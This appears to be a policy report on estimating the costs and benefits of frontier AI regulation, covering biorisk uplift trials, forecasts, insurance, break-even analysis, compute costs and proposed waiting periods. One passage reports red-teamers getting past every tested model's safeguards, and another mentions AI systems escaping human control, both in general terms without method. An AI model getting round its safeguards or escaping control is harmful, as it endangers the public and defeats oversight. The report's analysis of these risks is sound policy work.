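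A trial by the nonprofit Active Site gave a reason to doubt this. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. In the internet group 6.6% finished all three core tasks, against 5.2% in the AI group. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that forecasters had expected 12% in the internet group and 27% in the AI group.

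These percentages come from about five successes in one group and four in the other. By a rough calculation, the trial makes it unlikely that those models raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, though it can't exclude a gain of a few points. Righetti's scenario assumes a 10-point gain, but for influenza, which is harder to make than the harmless virus in the trial.

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the trial, a quarter of the full group had put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. Estimates were much closer together afterwards, so the results reduced disagreement more than they changed the median.

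The trial is dated because models have improved a great deal since, and it covers only laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with AI help. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% of the AI group succeeding, against 5% with the internet alone. For an agency that wants a better baseline risk, repeating the trial with current models would probably be more useful than another survey.

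### Whose forecasts have erred, and in which direction

Superforecasters and subject experts disagree about catastrophic risks, sometimes enormously. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction at 0.01%, and biological risk experts put it at 1%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* An agency that could work out which group to trust would narrow its range of estimates by a factor of 100.

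When forecasts of AI progress have been wrong, they have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to take until about 2030 to do what o3 did on the virology test by April 2025. Forecasts of how models would score on other tests in 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on a test of hacking skill, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 percentage points.

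Superforecasters and experts had both expected much slower progress on the virology test than AI made, but in the laboratory trial forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices. Superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for the AI group, while virologists were furthest off at 40%.

These errors can coexist, because the first is about how quickly models improve and the second is about how much an improved model helps a would-be attacker. An agency should probably give more weight to the rapid-progress row of the table above than most forecasters would have in 2024. It should be more sceptical of inferring from a high test score that a dangerous person could obtain a working weapon. Forecasts of AI catastrophes have no comparable track record, since no such catastrophe has happened.

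### Asking insurers to price disasters

An agency also needs to know how much harm a disaster would do, and insurers estimate losses as part of their business. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government copy an exercise it already runs for terrorism.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program under which the federal government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has used a yearly "data call" to ask insurers what they would lose in a detailed imaginary attack. All but the smallest insurers must reply, and at least 90% do. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded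 $240 billion. The whole program costs $4 million to $7 million a year, about 1% of the cost of a $500 million rule.

For AI, the Treasury would write scenarios such as an AI-assisted attack on the banking system. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that insurers already know much of what they would need, because an attack that cripples a cloud provider would cause about the same losses whether or not the attacker used AI. They accept that an AI disaster could be global and could set off other disasters, which would make it harder to price than a bomb in one city.

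The data call covers the size of the loss but not its probability, so it would give an agency only part of what it needs. An insurer's loss is also much smaller than society's. The 2024 scenario, a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, covered property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims. A worker's death costs the insurer far less than $10 million, and a child's death might cost it nothing. Insurers' estimates would therefore be most useful for attacks on computers and infrastructure, and least useful for epidemics.

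Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, would add the probabilities. One team would write detailed stories of disasters that haven't happened. Underwriters, the people who set insurance terms, would then estimate how often each might occur and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the writers would use what they learned in the next round. The mathematics comes from insurance. Total losses over a period are the sum

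*X* = *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Z*<sub>N</sub>,

where *N* is the number of disasters, which varies at random, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If disasters arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost μ on average, the expected yearly loss is λ × μ.

Suppose a team writes four scenarios, and underwriters give each a 1 in 500 chance a year and an average loss of $250 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, so a rule that costs $500 million a year would have to prevent a quarter of it to break even. An analyst who relied on past events alone would estimate no loss. The paper's main claim is that relying on past events alone is a systematic error, because it counts disasters that nobody has imagined or that haven't yet happened as zero.

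The paper recommends keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This seems wise, since people who invent a vivid story tend to overrate it. Even then, two scenarios may describe the same event in different words, and adding them would count it twice. Disasters that no one thought of would still be missing. Car insurers learn from a huge number of crashes every year, but underwriters of AI catastrophes could wait decades to learn whether 1 in 500 was right. Their figures would still be guesses, though more orderly ones that critics could examine.

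Insurers may also be reluctant. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them as pulling back from AI, and EconoFact reports that they lack reliable data on large AI losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors this autumn that a catastrophic incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Insurers could still answer a questionnaire without selling policies, but Carpenter and his co-authors value underwriters' estimates partly because underwriters have money at stake. Insurers have money at stake in terrorism because the law requires them to offer coverage. Unless Congress did the same for AI, an insurer would lose nothing by sending the Treasury a careless estimate.

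### Break-even analysis and its limits

When an agency can estimate the harm from a catastrophe but can't easily say how much a rule would change its probability, it can calculate how large the risk reduction would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. OMB recommended this approach in 2023 and warned agencies not to give the impression that they know whether a rule has positive net benefits when they don't.

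At $10 million per statistical life, a disaster that kills 1 million Americans does $10 trillion of harm. A frontier AI rule that costs $500 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. For a disaster that kills 100,000, the reduction must be 0.05 points. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, both thresholds fall by about 30%.

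OMB also suggested showing how two unknowns combine. The table does this for the baseline risk and the share of that risk the rule would have to remove.

| Baseline risk per year | Share to remove if the disaster kills 100,000 Americans | Share to remove if it kills 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Impossible | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.5% |

Righetti considers an epidemic that would kill about 100,000 Americans if it struck every country equally, and he puts its yearly chance at 1% once AI can help attackers. Without AI the chance would be 0.15%, so a rule for AI developers can reduce only the other 0.85 percentage points. To break even, the rule would have to remove about 6% of that added risk, or 10% on his reviewers' figures. If current models help novices no more than the 2025 models did in the trial, AI may add less than 0.05 points, which is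 too little for the rule to pay for itself by preventing epidemics alone.

Daniel Farber's *Breaking Bad? The Uneasy Case for Regulatory Breakeven Analysis* and Cass Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification*, both from 2014, discuss the weakness of this method. A low threshold shows little unless someone can argue that the rule reaches it. If the disaster would kill every American, a $500 million rule breaks even by cutting the yearly chance by about 1 in 6.6 million. A useless rule with the same cost, such as one requiring developers to paint their data centers green, would have the same threshold as a good one. The largest imaginable disasters have the lowest thresholds and are also the ones people understand least.

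Sunstein thinks the method works better when an agency can set a lower or upper limit on the benefit. An upper limit is sometimes easy to find because a rule can't remove more risk than there is, which is why the table marks one case as impossible. Setting a lower limit requires evidence about the rule itself.

An agency could make its argument easier to check by splitting the risk reduction into steps. Suppose a rule covers 80% of the models that attackers could use. It changes the precautions for 30% of the models it covers, and the new precautions stop 25% of the attacks that would have used those models. The rule then removes 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 6%, of the risk that AI adds, which is just enough on Righetti's figures. Critics can dispute each of the three percentages separately, and each is closer to something observable than the 6% is.

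### Whether rules would change what developers do

A rule can't reduce risk if developers already take the precautions it requires. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would score 54%.

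Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many promised only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Several measured acceptable risk by comparison with competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Some had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

These scores suggest that a rule could require much more than companies now promise. Laws that only enforce existing promises would change less. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The threat of fines gives developers a reason to promise less, because a framework with few commitments leaves little to violate.

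The scores are seriously limited as evidence for a regulatory impact analysis because they measure companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. No one has shown that a company scoring 54% would have fewer incidents than one scoring 18%. An outside audit could reveal what companies do, but it prevents an attack only if the developer fixes the problems the auditors find.

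Insurers might push developers toward more care without a detailed federal rule. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes cases in which insurers enforced safety codes, audited customers or paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risk to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. He thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. For frontier AI, he would have Congress require coverage and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one that developers own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer. His proposal is itself a frontier AI rule, so an agency or Congress would still have to estimate what it would achieve.

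### Whether the precautions would work

Safeguards against misuse mostly slow attackers down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that this took hours of expert work on a newer model, compared with minutes on an earlier one. Hours of work would hardly stop a determined group with the right skills, but they might well stop the lone novice in Righetti's scenario. Righetti attributes most of the risk that AI adds to people who lack advanced training in laboratory biology.

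Safeguards against losing control of an AI system are much less developed. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe research they hope to do. An agency could order developers to finish that research, but it couldn't say how much danger the result would remove. Many of the largest estimates of harm are based on loss of control, so a rule aimed at it would have a very low break-even threshold, but there would be almost no evidence that the rule would reach it.

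### Models that a rule can't reach

A rule that covers only commercial models works only temporarily if models with public weights catch up. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year for ten years, or $5 billion in total, and removes 30% of the 0.85 percentage points of risk that AI adds in Righetti's scenario. For a disaster that kills 100,000 Americans, the reduction is worth $2.55 billion a year, or $25.5 billion over the decade. If attackers can download an equally capable model after one year, the benefit ends then, and the rule's costs exceed its benefits by about $2.5 billion. An American rule could also cover American developers who publish weights, but not companies elsewhere. The experts who expected safeguards to cut the epidemic risk to 0.4% assumed that frontier models would stay private.

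Developers might also move abroad to escape a rule, but an epidemic that began with a model built there could still reach the United States. If a rule would otherwise remove 12% of the risk that AI adds, and developers' leaving halved that reduction, the rule would still achieve the 6% it needs to break even. It could even increase the risk if developers moved somewhere with weaker security, where models are easier to steal.

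How many developers would leave the United States probably depends on what the rule applies to. A rule for every model on sale there gives them little reason to move, because they would have to comply or lose their American customers wherever they were based, but a rule for research done there gives them a much stronger reason.

### Protecting society instead

An agency has to compare a frontier AI rule with its alternatives, including some that don't regulate AI. Better vaccines, air filters and early detection make an attack less likely to become an epidemic, whichever AI model the attacker used, if any. In Righetti's scenario, halving the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic would cut the yearly risk from 1.0% to 0.5%. To match that, a frontier AI rule would have to remove 59% of the risk that AI adds.

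Protection of this kind works only against a specific threat, as vaccines do against a virus and software fixes do against cyberattacks. Nobody knows what would protect society from a system that had escaped human control, which is one reason to prefer rules that apply before a model exists or leaves the laboratory. Protection may also cost far more than a rule, as Shulman and Thornley's $176 billion estimate for biodefence suggests.

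A frontier AI rule and better defences each lower the value of the other, as in Shulman and Thornley's pathogen example. Suppose a rule costing $500 million would remove 10% of the risk that AI adds. Without better defences, the rule reduces risk by 0.085 percentage points a year, worth $850 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test. If the government has already halved the chance that an attack takes off, the same rule reduces risk by only 0.0425 points, worth $425 million, and it fails.

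## What a frontier AI rule would cost

Most of the break-even figures above assume that a rule costs $500 million a year. A real rule could cost anywhere from $10 million to more than $500 billion a year, depending on what it requires developers to do. To comply, developers spend money on staff, tests, audits and security. Some rules also make them shift computing power from customers or research to safety work. If a rule slows AI down, people also get the benefits of AI later.

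### Staff, tests, audits and security

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might sidestep the European Union's AI Act, cites one estimate that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for an AI system and another that it could add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% figure to Laurer and colleagues, who published it in 2021, three years before the Act became law.

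Both figures concern AI systems in general, and they imply very different costs for a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts this year's frontier training programs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. On a $500 million program, 17% is $85 million, nearly 200 times the €400,000. Neither figure is a good basis for a regulatory impact analysis. A safety report doesn't cost more to write when the developer buys more chips, so a percentage probably overstates the cost for the largest models, while €400,000 would pay for very little expert testing.

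An agency would do better to count people and equipment. If a rule makes each developer employ 50 more people on testing, reporting and security, at $1 million each, and spend $25 million on computing power for the tests, it costs each developer $75 million a year. That is 15% of a $500 million training program, 0.25% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion, and less than a thousandth of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

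The same $75 million would hurt a smaller developer badly. California's SB-53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run of that size costs about $100 million.

Outside audits add costs that are easy to overlook. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors judge a company's practices against standards and check its safety claims, using non-public information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) names the main inputs in its title. A developer would have to pay the auditors and build a secure way for them to examine its models. Each new person with access also slightly raises the chance of a leak.

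Some of these costs already belong in the baseline. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that build stronger models to safety work. Assuming each costs $1 million a year, that is over $100 million a year, and the company also loses whatever those people would have built. If a rule later required the same work, an agency could count its cost only for rivals that had done less.

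### Computing power taken from other uses

A one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, so moving even a small share of a lab's computing power to safety research is expensive. Gan models a lab that initially gives 50% of its computing power to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In one of his cases, the regulator raises the safety share to about 15%, and the customers' share falls to about 35%. Ten percent of a $40 billion data center is $4 billion of equipment. If it lasted five years, it would cost $800 million a year before electricity, about ten times the staff and testing bill above.

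Gan measures the cost by what customers lose. He assumes the value of AI services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, so customers who lose 22% of their computing power lose 11.5% of the value. Over the 18 months his model covers, that loss equals the two months of services mentioned earlier. The same loss is 0.37% of five years' services, because computing power and model quality grow so fast. An agency should therefore state the period whenever it reports such a percentage.

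In return, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. These results assume that the lab does more of the extra safety work early, when it protects against more of the later danger. Gan adds up the danger over time as *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. The extra safety work cuts *H* by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

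| Assumption | Value in Gan's baseline |
|---|---|
| Time from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the top experts | 18 months at full speed |
| Effect of a 12-month pause at the start | Cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, or from 25% to 10% |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated computing power | Half |
| Return on computing power for the other half | Four times as much doubles the learning |
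| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months |
| Timing of the danger | Three quarters comes in the second half of AI's development, and none after the end |
| What customers can use afterward | All the computing power that research frees |

The assumed effect of a pause matters most, because Gan uses it to set how productive safety research is. With his numbers, a year of safety work at the ordinary 5% share removes almost two thirds of all later danger. He took the assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but chose himself to apply it to a pause at the start. The benefit would be much smaller for the same cost if a year of research revealed much less about controlling advanced AI, or if the danger continued after AI beat the top experts.

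AI companies' actual accounts could change whether the cost of a rule should fall on research or on customers. In the model, once research takes more than about 64% of compute spending, slowing research is better than taking more from customers, even if customers could use all the compute this frees. By Gan's reading, Anthropic's paying customers receive at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending, which at the low end leaves 73% for other uses.

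Slowing research delays stronger models. In the model, halving research's share of computing power slows research by about 30%. This postpones the end of the 18 months by only 4.1 months, because the lab's total computing power keeps growing.

### Amodei's proposed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also limit the speed of development directly, by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers could still sell the new model during the wait, so unlike the release delays in earlier examples, this rule would delay users' access only to later models.

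Anthropic has taken two smaller steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on stronger ones. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend.

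Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the effects within a day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports their medians, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran their own estimates in the group's model. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
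|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks for AI that automates AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. A wait after every AI model has a larger effect because the delays add up and each one also slows work on the next model. But researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait adds much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slower development might bring.

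Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both he and Lifland could be right, since six weeks may be enough for a company to lose its lead even if the world gets dangerous AI only two or three days later. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and it reflects the company's expected profits, so it leaves out any losses to users.

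Critics find the waits far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants developers to stop. He supposes that AI might reach a critical level after six more generations, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add up to only 84 days. The AI Futures Project also wants longer waits, and favors pausing AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement.

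These estimates all depend on how fast AI would advance without a wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to automate AI research in 2027 if nobody slows down. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted their model and assumed that AI improves slowly at judging whether a test result reflects real progress. That assumption moved the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work from June 2027 to February 2029. An agency can't assume that a 60-day wait would cause the same 126-day delay in both cases.

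### What an analyst would need to price the wait

The simplest estimate multiplies the length of the delay by the yearly value of what arrives late. The table uses Gould and Bostock's 126 days for the delay and several invented values for the delayed AI. The last column shows how much, to justify its cost, the delay would have to reduce the chance that every American dies, at $10 million per statistical life. American output is about $31 trillion a year, and about 3 million Americans die each year.

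| What arrives 126 days late | Cost of the delay | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better models worth $40 billion a year | $14 billion | 1 in 240,000 |
| A 1% rise in output | $107 billion | 1 in 31,000 |
| A 10% rise in output | $1.1 trillion | 1 in 3,100 |
| Medicine that halves the death rate | 520,000 deaths | 1 in 640 |

The wait looks much worse if the danger is smaller than extinction. Against a disaster that would kill 1 million Americans, a wait that cost $1.1 trillion would have to lower the chance by about 11 percentage points to be worthwhile. The last row probably makes the wait look worse than it is, since many of the people who died during it would have been old, with fewer years left to live, and new medicines would take time to reach patients.

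If AI raised the growth rate of output and not just its level, the loss would recur every year. Suppose AI lifts yearly growth from 2% to 10%. An economy that makes this change 126 days late would be 2.7% smaller every year after that than if it had made the change on time, as long as faster growth lasts in both cases. At today's size, that is about $840 billion a year. The analyst must therefore decide whether AI would raise output once or raise its growth rate.

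Delaying dangerous and useful AI by the same 126 days makes nobody safer unless developers, governments or researchers use the time to reduce the risk, so the analyst also needs to know how they would use the delay. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much they might achieve, but only if one accepts his assumption about a pause.

Foreign competition further complicates the cost estimate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of such a lead. If Chinese developers then reached the same capabilities first, Americans might lose less of the benefit because they could use Chinese models, but the rule would also prevent less of the danger.

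### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Some economists have asked how much danger is worth accepting for the gains from AI. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The simple model in the working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats the use of AI as a choice of how many years of such growth to have.

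Each year of using the AI raises everyone's consumption by *g*, or 10%, and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average American's yearly consumption. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth *g*/δ, or ten, times their yearly consumption.

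How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. OMB set γ at 1.4 in 2023. The table gives Jones's results for γ values of 1, 2 and 3, along with the result of using his formula with OMB's value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
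| 1.4 (OMB's figure) | 9.6 | 2.6 times | 9% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, doubling someone's consumption adds the same satisfaction however rich she is, so she keeps accepting the risk to consume more. With a higher γ, she soon has most of the satisfaction that money can give her, so she has less reason to take the risk. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption, and people should not use the AI at any γ in the table. The answer is therefore very sensitive to δ, a risk that Jones admits he made up.

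Jones (2025) describes a one-time gamble in the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. People with log utility would accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone in return for 10% growth, while people with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less. If AI also cut death rates in half, even people with a γ of 3 would accept about 25%.

Longer lives raise the extinction risk a person would accept, because extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra money. Someone who faces a 2.5% chance of death each year expects to live 40 more years. If AI halved that chance, she would expect to live 80. Counting only years of life, she would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that gain. If she discounted future years at 2%, she would accept up to 28%, close to Jones's figure.

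If people are already rich, the table of delay costs therefore overstates the loss from late economic growth under a waiting period, but the loss from late cures stays large. An agency should ask what kind of AI progress the rule would slow. An exemption for medical work, like the earlier one for hospitals, would keep many of the benefits that matter most in Jones's argument.

His model can't show whether waiting is worthwhile, because the yearly danger in it never falls. People can only accept that danger or give up the growth. Supporters of waiting think the same growth would be less dangerous if it came later.

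### Learning about a danger before it becomes irreversible

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back.

A sector should switch only when the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss:

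α*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − α)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

*Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> are the quality of the old and new technologies, *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. α is how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is now the harm it would do there. The factor μλη is the probability that disaster is coming (μ), times its yearly arrival rate (λ), times the chance that the sector can't switch back (η). The bracket is the total the sector would lose from then on.

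Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and grows at 2%, the new one produces 120 and grows at 4%, and the discount rate is 7%. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it arrives at a rate of 10% a year. Half of the sectors can't switch back, and if the disaster strikes they suffer harm worth 1.5 times what the new technology produces. Switching now gains a sector 20 a year, but the expected loss is 1% of 4,000, or 40 a year, so the sector should wait.

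Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. After four years, that chance has fallen to about 14% and the new technology's advantage has grown. The gain from switching and the expected loss are then both about 32, so the sector should switch.

If the new technology grows at 6% instead of 4%, the sector should wait more than six years to adopt it, a result Acemoglu and Lensman call paradoxical. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also makes the permanent harm grow faster, and a short delay gives up little compared with the long future in which the sector will use the technology. So a claim that AI is improving faster than expected isn't by itself a reason not to wait.

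The model supports waits of years, during which people learn whether the technology is harmful. In the example, 60 days without a disaster would lower the chance that one is coming from 20% to only 19.7%, so a short wait needs tests that reveal more than waiting alone would. The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gan notes from other work that faster adoption is generally better when people learn mainly by using it.

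Acemoglu and Lensman think unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Their best remedy is a tax that differs by sector. Their alternative, where governments can't impose such a tax, is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. That would cost society less than restricting every use, but it would help little if the danger comes from the developer's own laboratory.

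### How racing changes the cost

A developer's estimate of a rule's cost may be unreliable, because the estimate depends on whether rivals must obey too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies, each spends a larger share on speed, and the chance of disaster rises. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

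In an invented example, four companies race for a prize worth $100 billion, and a disaster would cost each of them $200 billion whether or not it raced. If all four race, the chance of disaster is 30%. Each company then expects to win $17.5 billion (a quarter of 70% of the prize) and lose $60 billion from a disaster, for a net loss of $42.5 billion. If one company drops out and the chance of disaster falls only to 28%, that company expects to lose $56 billion and cannot win the prize. So it stays in, although all four would be better off if nobody raced.

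In such a case, the profits a company would lose by slowing down alone would greatly overstate the cost of a rule that bound all four. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which summarizes the work, adds that if a company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals may slow down too. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small test of that idea, although Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and the model requires a commitment that rivals believe.

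Limiting every company's computing power doesn't always reduce risk. When there are few companies, more resources can make the race safer because each company has enough for both speed and safety. A cap could therefore increase the risk an agency expected it to reduce.

Companies might also slow down without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, where a disaster would end both companies' profits. In one outcome, both pause while their models are only a little too capable for existing safety methods, then race once the models are far beyond that point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the broader result that the race can go on forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder to slow down together. If this is right, rules that let companies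 see one another's capabilities could delay development somewhat at a low economic cost.

These models explain why racing might be wasteful, but they represent companies and payoffs too simply to provide a dollar figure for an impact analysis. They also leave out most of what customers lose when companies slow down, which is the main cost of delay.

### Which cost is largest, and what would narrow the range

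Compliance is nearly the whole cost of a reporting rule. If five developers each spent $2 million a year on reports, the total would be $10 million a year. Even if an agency underestimated that total by a factor of ten, the rule would still be cheap compared with any of these companies' training budgets.

A testing rule costs more, and its largest cost depends on whether testing delays the release. With the staff and computing power described above, five developers would spend $375 million a year. If they test while they finish their models, that may be the whole cost. But if users would gain $40 billion a year from new models and the tests delay each release, the delay costs more than the tests after about three and a half days. A two-week delay costs $1.5 billion, four times as much as the tests. An agency could save more by setting a firm deadline for reviewers than by shortening the list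 of tests.

Delay is by far the largest cost of a waiting period. The estimates above range from $14 billion to more than $1 trillion, while monitoring compliance might cost tens of millions, so better accounting of staff time would barely change the result.

The most useful data would come from developers. Comparing the start and end dates of their safety tests with release dates would show how often testing delays a release. Records of how they divide computing power among customers, safety research and other research would show whether the burden of a rule would fall mainly on users or on research progress. To value the delay, researchers could repeat Collis and Brynjolfsson's survey but ask about going back to last year's model instead of giving up AI.

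Anthropic could use its 14-day waits to measure how much research slows when staff can't use the newest model, which is the hardest number to estimate. It could compare researchers' progress during each wait with their progress afterward. Even the overall effect of AI on research is uncertain. The evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Lifland and colleagues. The more researchers slow down without the newest model, the more a 60-day wait would cost and the more time it would give safety work to catch up.

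## Whether the analysis has decided anything

An agency with access to developers' records could estimate the cost of a frontier AI rule fairly well. No government seems to have published such an estimate alongside a monetary value for the benefits. Frontier AI measures so far have come with a partial analysis or none.

| Measure | Economic analysis | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's reporting proposal, 2024 | Paperwork estimate | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together |
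| EU AI Act, proposed in 2021 | Full impact assessment, written before the Act covered general-purpose models | €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system |
| California's SB 53 (2025) and SB 813 (proposed 2025) | Legislative staff's estimate of the state's own costs | None for developers or the public |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No regulatory impact analysis | None |
| Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | None | None |

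### The figures behind the rules so far

The Commerce Department's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), is the closest the federal government has come to a frontier AI rule. American companies would have had to notify the department every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about their security, who held the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests.

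The Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. It estimated that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, and gave no dollar figure for costs or benefits. At an assumed $200 an hour, the paperwork would cost $1 million a year, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one death every 14 years. Commerce instead justified the rule by the needs of national defense, saying officials had to know whether models were reliable enough for military products and whether enemies could misuse them.

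The size of the costs and benefits had no visible effect on whether the rule was adopted. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule.

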